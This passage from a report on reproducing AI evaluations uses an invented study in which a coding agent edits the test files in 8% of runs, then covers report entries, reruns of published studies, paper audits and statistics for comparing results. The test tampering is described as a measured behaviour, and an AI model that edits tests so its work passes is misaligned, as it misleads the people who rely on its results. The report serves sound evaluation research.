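| METR protocol (example, version 0.1) | — | — | — | Check for faults | Repeat until the interval clears the threshold | 95% interval | Read runs below full marks | Should allow an outside audit |
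| EU code, Appendix 3 (voluntary route to legal compliance) | General | General | General | General | General | General | General | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| ReproEvalCard (proposal) | General | General | Randomness controls | Saved search documents | — | — | Intermediate traces | — |
| Drift-audit artifact (proposal) | In the metadata | In the metadata | General | — | — | — | — | Script for rerunning the probes |
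| Conference guidance in *A Matter of TASTE* (reproducibility question only) | General | General | General | General | — | — | — | — |
| ACM badges (voluntary award) | General | General | General | General | — | — | — | Required for the results badges |

None of these documents states how close a second result must be to count as the same. A second team that followed all of them and measured 5% tampering instead of 8% could not tell whether it had reproduced the study. The first team can settle this by stating in advance how large a difference it would count as a failure to reproduce. None of the documents requires a provider to keep the tested model available either, although the ICML paper recommends that providers publish machine-readable records of changes in behaviour.

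The Network also does not specify which items a team with little money should record first. The sensible priority is whatever nobody can recreate later. For a rented model, that means the exact requests, the raw responses and the transcripts. But a team can tidy its code or recalculate a margin of error years later.

### Publishing tasks without training the next model on them

Published tasks and transcripts let others find mistakes and study behaviour that the original team did not count. They can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score higher than they would on unfamiliar tasks. Transcripts carry more risk than the tasks alone because they include worked solutions. In the invented study, a later model that had learned the repairs would probably tamper less, as would an agent that finds a leaked answer.

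The simplest remedy is to keep some material private. The Network suggests withholding the questions, the answers or both, and METR has teams develop their methods on public tasks and take the final measurement on private ones. But users of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reported faults in its tasks, which outsiders cannot do when tasks are private. Every run on a rented model also sends the task to the provider, so the task is not fully private. Providers differ in how long they keep such data.

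A neutral organisation can hold the tasks instead. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which data owners submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. NIST then tests volunteered models in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. The first three tasks involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet help anyone who tests coding agents. Readers would also have to rely on NIST and the data owner to notice errors in the data.

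The hypothetical team could publish half of its tasks and keep the other half private. If a later model tampers much less on the public half, it has probably seen those tasks. But with a random split, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points, which is larger than the 8% rate itself. Putting five of the ten affected tasks in each half would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points if the later model tampers on the same tasks. If it tampers on different ones, much of the uncertainty would return.

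### Withholding dangerous methods

Contamination could make the next measurement unreliable, and some disclosures could also help someone do harm. If the agent in the cyberattack version of the study broke into a server through an unpatched vulnerability, its transcript would show readers how to do the same.

Removing the dangerous steps makes a transcript safer to publish, but readers often need those steps to judge whether the grader was right. Another option is to show the full record only to chosen reviewers. The EU code's external evaluators work under strict security and confidentiality protocols, and OpenAI let METR examine the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack on its own premises. Readers then depend on the reviewers' competence and independence, and on whether the company lets the reviewers describe what they found. NIST's closed testing is also meant for data that should not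 become public, and it has the limits already described.

A team that withholds transcripts can still publish the count for each task, the grader's code and a cryptographic hash of every withheld file. A reviewer who later gets access can use the hashes to check that nobody has altered the files.

The risk of misuse is a weak reason to keep details of the coding study secret, because anyone who can program already knows how to delete a failing test. Contamination is a better reason, but it justifies withholding only some of the tasks.

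### A report entry for the invented study

Every detail in this entry is invented, including the model's name.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these 100 tasks, with this scaffold and these instructions, the agent edited the tests in 8% of runs. The study does not estimate the rate among real users |
| Model | `coder-2-2026-01-15`, a dated snapshot. Every response returned this name |
| Provider and dates | The developer's own endpoint, 9 to 11 March 2026. The provider keeps requests for 30 days and states that it does not train on them |
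| Settings | Medium reasoning effort and at most 16,000 tokens per reply. The endpoint accepts no temperature, top-p or seed. Safeguards on and web search off |
| Scaffold and tools | Inspect and the team's agent code, with a commit hash and lock file for both. A command line and a text editor |
| Instructions | Repair the program. The machine is offline. The instructions neither allow nor forbid editing the tests. Full text published |
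| Environment | A new Docker container for every run, from an image fixed by digest. Two processors, 2 GB of memory reserved, a kill limit of 6 GB and 30 minutes per run. The manifest gives the rest |
| Isolation | No network. Each container tried several outside addresses before its run and reached none. The logs show no later attempts and there were no incidents |
| Tasks | 100 faulty programs written by the team. It tuned the instructions on 30 other tasks, trying four wordings |
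| Plan | Registered before the first of the 500 runs, with no later changes |
| Definition and grader | Tampering is any difference between the original test files and those at the end of a run. A program compares the files |
| Runs | Five per task. The team repeated three runs after the endpoint failed and excluded none of the final 500 |
| Result | 40 of 500 runs, or 8%. Four of five runs on each of ten tasks, and none on the other ninety |
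| Uncertainty | 6.8% to 9.2% for these tasks. Roughly 4.4% to 14% for tasks that the same team might write in the same way |
| Voiced suspicion of a test | In 100 runs, two of them with tampering. In the other 400 runs, 38 involved tampering. Counts for each task published |
| Transcript review | A language model flagged 50 runs, including 38 of the 40 with tampering. People read all 50 and the two it missed |
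| Control | The same 500 runs with a downloaded model at temperature 0.7, with batch invariance on. Digests of the weights and all seeds published |
| Public files | The grader, the scaffold, the results of all 500 runs, and the tasks and transcripts for 50 tasks, five of them affected |
| Private files | The other 50 tasks and their transcripts, with published digests. Other teams can have them if they agree not to publish them |
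| Test for a later team | A rerun with the same snapshot fails to reproduce the result if its rate on these tasks differs by more than 3 points |
| Known gaps | The provider's hardware, numerical precision, serving software and batch sizes. Nobody outside the team has repeated the study |

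## Repeating a published test

Good records make it possible to repeat a study, but someone still has to repeat it to find out whether the result holds. Angermeir and colleagues tried this with 85 papers that used language models, all from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with materials that looked complete. The researchers could run only five of those 18 studies. They partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

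Of the 85 studies, 16 used no OpenAI model and another 64 lacked materials that would run, so nobody knows whether their results hold. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) misquotes this finding as a failure to reproduce any of the 85.

### Five studies run again

Angermeir and colleagues ran each experiment up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They then used a Bayesian bootstrap to estimate the range that would contain 95% of such scores. This method repeatedly gives the observed scores different random weights. They counted a published value as likely to be reproducible if it lay inside the range.

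| What the study tested | Published values inside the range | Example: published value | Example: range in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | None | 79.9% correct from Python | 45.6 to 55.3% |
| Summarising code | None | Score of 16.96 for Java | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 | Score of 11.8 for correct patterns | 7.5 to 9.2 |
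| Finding security flaws in code | About two thirds | Precision of 75.2% | 53.1 to 81.5% |
| Extracting structure from software logs | 25 of 32 | Score of 0.881 on one set of logs | 0.896 to 0.902 |

The noisier a measure is, the easier this criterion is to pass. The security study's precision varied so much between reruns that a published figure of either 55% or 80% would have passed. The log study failed on some values that differed from the reruns by less than 0.02. A team can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a difference matters, as the invented team did with its limit of 3 points.

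The original figures may also have been correct when first measured. Several papers did not give an exact model version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Their reruns did not reproduce most of the numbers in the study of search patterns, but they did show the same general trends. In the reruns of the code-summarising study, its proposed method of adding information to prompts did worse than the baseline for two of the three programming languages.

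Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with language models. Among the 18 studies with promising materials, six had missing files, six had problems with package versions, five had errors in the code and four had incomplete instructions. Five depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, the only cause specific to commercial models. Many of the 85 papers did not reach this stage. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and eight identified the model only by a label such as "ChatGPT".

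ACM's artifact badges were a poor guide to which materials would work. Of the 16 papers with the "Reusable" badge, which requires complete, working and well-documented materials, eight did not meet those requirements a year later. Most of the materials had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers had missed faults or other software the materials relied on had changed. Among the five studies that ran, results partly reproduced for one of the three with an evaluation badge and one of the two without. Five studies are too few to show whether badges help.

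### Audits of many papers

Researchers can check far more studies by reading the papers and files without running anything. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, did this for 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They found access or licensing problems in 35.9%, missing or incomplete code in 35.5%, unspecified versions in 32.2% and poorly described environments in 21.1%. Only 13.3% had none of the problems they looked for.

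These percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. A paper that relied on a proprietary model could count as having an access problem no matter how well it documented its work. On the other hand, 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, but the survey recorded a problem with the model description in only 59.

In the survey's counts for 2025, code problems affected 21% of the 34 papers with badges and 34% of those without. Unspecified versions affected 50% of the papers with badges and 39% of the others. Reviewers may therefore be checking that the code runs at the time of review, but not that it will still run after its packages are updated. Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of recent artifacts with a "Functional" badge fail within months, but they describe no reruns that could establish this.

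In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) looked for nine methodological pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was failing to identify the model precisely, which affected 73.6% of the papers throughout, and none of them discussed it.

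Evertz and colleagues then ran four case studies to see how much the pitfalls can matter:

- They repeated a published method for detecting hate speech with three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family. The models caught 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. The newer two set a higher threshold for hate, and one classed an insult as merely toxic.
- They added a fifth of the test data to a model's training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.
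- They measured the length of vulnerable functions in three datasets. About half were longer than 512 tokens, the most that some models in eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities could read. Those models may never have seen the flaw.
- They trained a small coding model on its own output for ten generations, and its output became steadily less stable.

These cases were chosen to illustrate the risks, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how wrong the results in the 72 papers are.

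### Reading the files or running the study

An audit can find faults that a rerun would repeat. For example, if the test answers were in a model's training data, a second team using the same model will get the same inflated score. Audits can also cover studies that can no longer be rerun, and most of the 85 papers can only be checked this way.

Auditors often have to infer a problem from indirect evidence. Evertz and colleagues considered test data likely to have leaked if the dataset was public before the model's training ended. They asked seven models to complete 100 change descriptions and 100 functions from one well-known public dataset, and no model completed any of them. The models could still have trained on the data without memorising it, but the result shows how uncertain the inference is.

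Rerunning a published test shows how much its result changes and uncovers faults that a reader can miss. Thirteen of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined looked complete until someone tried to use the files. Reruns take time and money. They are also possible only for the better-documented studies, so their success rate does not apply to a whole field.

AI agents are making reruns faster. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve rerunning research code. The best agent got every task right, though the tasks came from papers whose code was known to work. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent finished in less than half the time.

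In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a more typical selection of 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They set the target result and the acceptable error for each paper beforehand. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results for papers with released code, data and model weights. For papers with no released code, the best rate was 15%. These rates reflect the agents' abilities more than the papers' reproducibility, because many failures came from the agents' mistakes. None of the four agents used a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

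### Finding out why two results differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, examined why the same benchmark can give different scores and found that faults at the companies serving the models were the largest source of error. When it sent the same science questions to open-weight models through different companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and others had lower length limits than they advertised. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so a model scored the same at all three levels. Newer models had more of these problems. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so a team that retries them should see smaller differences.

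An agent's score also depends heavily on its scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold altered scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Nadgir and colleagues found a much larger gap on their tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Changing the prompt and temperature had less effect on simple questions. One model's score on 198 science questions ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could produce.

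These findings suggest an order for tracing a discrepancy. It starts with causes that are common and easy to check in the existing logs, because a fault there can make the later comparisons meaningless. In the invented study, the second team would check:

1. Provider faults. The team looks for failed requests, cut-off replies and ignored settings, and also checks its own software. Sarkar first reported that models from two developers were inaccessible, then found that his own program gave up after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. He withdrew the finding.
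2. The scaffold and environment. The team compares versions, settings and time limits with the first team's manifest.
3. The prompt. It compares the full text that reached the model, including anything the scaffold added.
4. The grader. It regrades the first team's saved files and recalculates the 8% from them.
5. The model. It compares the model names in the responses and runs the downloaded control model on the same tasks.
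6. Chance. It calculates how large a gap 500 new runs could produce if nothing had changed.

The team can do the last calculation at any time, but it should check the other possible causes before attributing a small gap to chance, because a provider fault can also produce one.

### Comparing the two results task by task

Suppose the second team finds tampering in 60 of 500 runs, or 12%, compared with 8% in the original test. The agent still tampers in four of five runs on each of the same ten tasks, and now does so on five others. The remaining 85 tasks still show no tampering.

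For a claim about these exact tasks, the standard error of the first rate was 0.63 points, and that of the second is 0.77. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.63² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.0 point

The 4-point gap is therefore about four standard errors. This calculation assumes that a task with no tampering in five runs could never have any, which slightly overstates the certainty of the result. A test that shuffles each task's ten runs between the two studies avoids this assumption and still gives about 3.6 standard errors. Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, which also exceeds the first team's limit of 3 points. If both teams used the same snapshot, the second has failed to reproduce the result.

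The evidence about other, similar tasks is much weaker. The team uses the same formula as for a single result on similar tasks, but replaces each task's rate with the change in that rate. Five tasks changed by 0.8 and 95 did not change, so the standard error is 1.75 points and the gap is 2.3 standard errors. A gap of that size would normally count as significant, but only five tasks changed. The team therefore also uses a sign test. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the probability that all five changes would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or p = 0.06, so the team can't be confident that the rate has risen on similar tasks.

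A comparison of the two overall rates that ignores which tasks they came from would miss the change altogether.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Size of the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Similar tasks, compared task by task | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Similar tasks, comparing only the two overall rates | 3.75 | 1.1 |

The comparison of overall rates counts the differences between tasks as noise, even though both teams used the same tasks.

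*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to extend the paired test to several sets of results on the same questions, which is useful if a third team repeats the study. Teams can also check a method on a case where they know the answer. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where any reported change must be a false alarm.

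Since only the five new tasks changed, the team would first look for something those tasks share, such as a package that now prints a different error message. If the downloaded model also tampers more on those five tasks than it did before, the cause is probably in the environment.

### A method from clinical psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem when judging whether a patient has improved, because a small change in a questionnaire score may only reflect the questionnaire's imprecision. The Reliable Change Index, introduced in 1991, is the change in score divided by the expected measurement error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real change.

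Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied this to new versions of language models, with each test question in the place of a patient. He had each model answer 2,000 questions ten times and calculated its success rate on every question. To measure reliability, *r*, he repeatedly split the ten answers into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed. If SD is the spread of success rates across questions, then

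SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*) and index = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

Here SEM is the measurement error of one version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions on one question.

Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Results improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. The average alone does not show that the newer model did worse on law.

The method has a serious weakness in this form because it uses the same measurement error for every question. Most questions were always right or always wrong, so the average error is very small, and a difference of two correct answers in ten counts as a reliable change. But if a model's true success rate on a question were 50% in both versions, its scores would differ by at least that much about half the time.

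This matters less for the Qwen comparison, where the typical change among the flagged questions was nine answers in ten, than for a second comparison, between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where the changes were smaller. The paper also gives two incompatible totals for the number of Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. All four models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

Cacioli's main recommendation, to report how many items changed as well as the average, is still good. In the invented study, the agent could have stopped tampering on all ten original tasks and started on fifteen others. The rate would again be 12%, but 25 tasks would have changed instead of five. With only five runs per task, a change from none to four is weak evidence about any one task. The team should run the changed tasks again, perhaps 20 times each, and judge them by the new runs alone, because it picked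 those tasks for their unusual results.

### When the original model is gone

Many published studies can no longer be rerun exactly. Among 74,029 papers on language processing, Dong and colleagues found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3% of those papers had used at least one model that its provider had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. These figures are approximate because only 14% of the model mentions gave an exact snapshot, and the rest had to be matched to a model family where possible.

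Saved outputs still allow other researchers to test the grading and analysis. Sarkar did this with his own study, without collecting new responses, after half of its models were no longer available. He had measured some prompts more than once, and found that two reasonable rules for combining the measurements gave different figures for four of the eight models. He also compared the saved outputs with the correct answers and found that one model could be more consistent than another but less accurate.

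Researchers can also test the tasks with a model that still exists. If a current agent tampers on the same ten tasks, something about those tasks probably encourages tampering. If it doesn't, the original 8% may still have been right, because the new agent may behave differently. The downloaded control model is a better check, because its weights have not changed.

Explaining why the original model acted as it did is much harder. Sarkar could not confirm that his 60-second limit had caused the failures, because the provider had withdrawn the models.

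Dong and colleagues propose a checklist under which a paper that uses a hosted model would include the raw outputs, report results from a named open-weight substitute, or state that exact repetition will become impossible.
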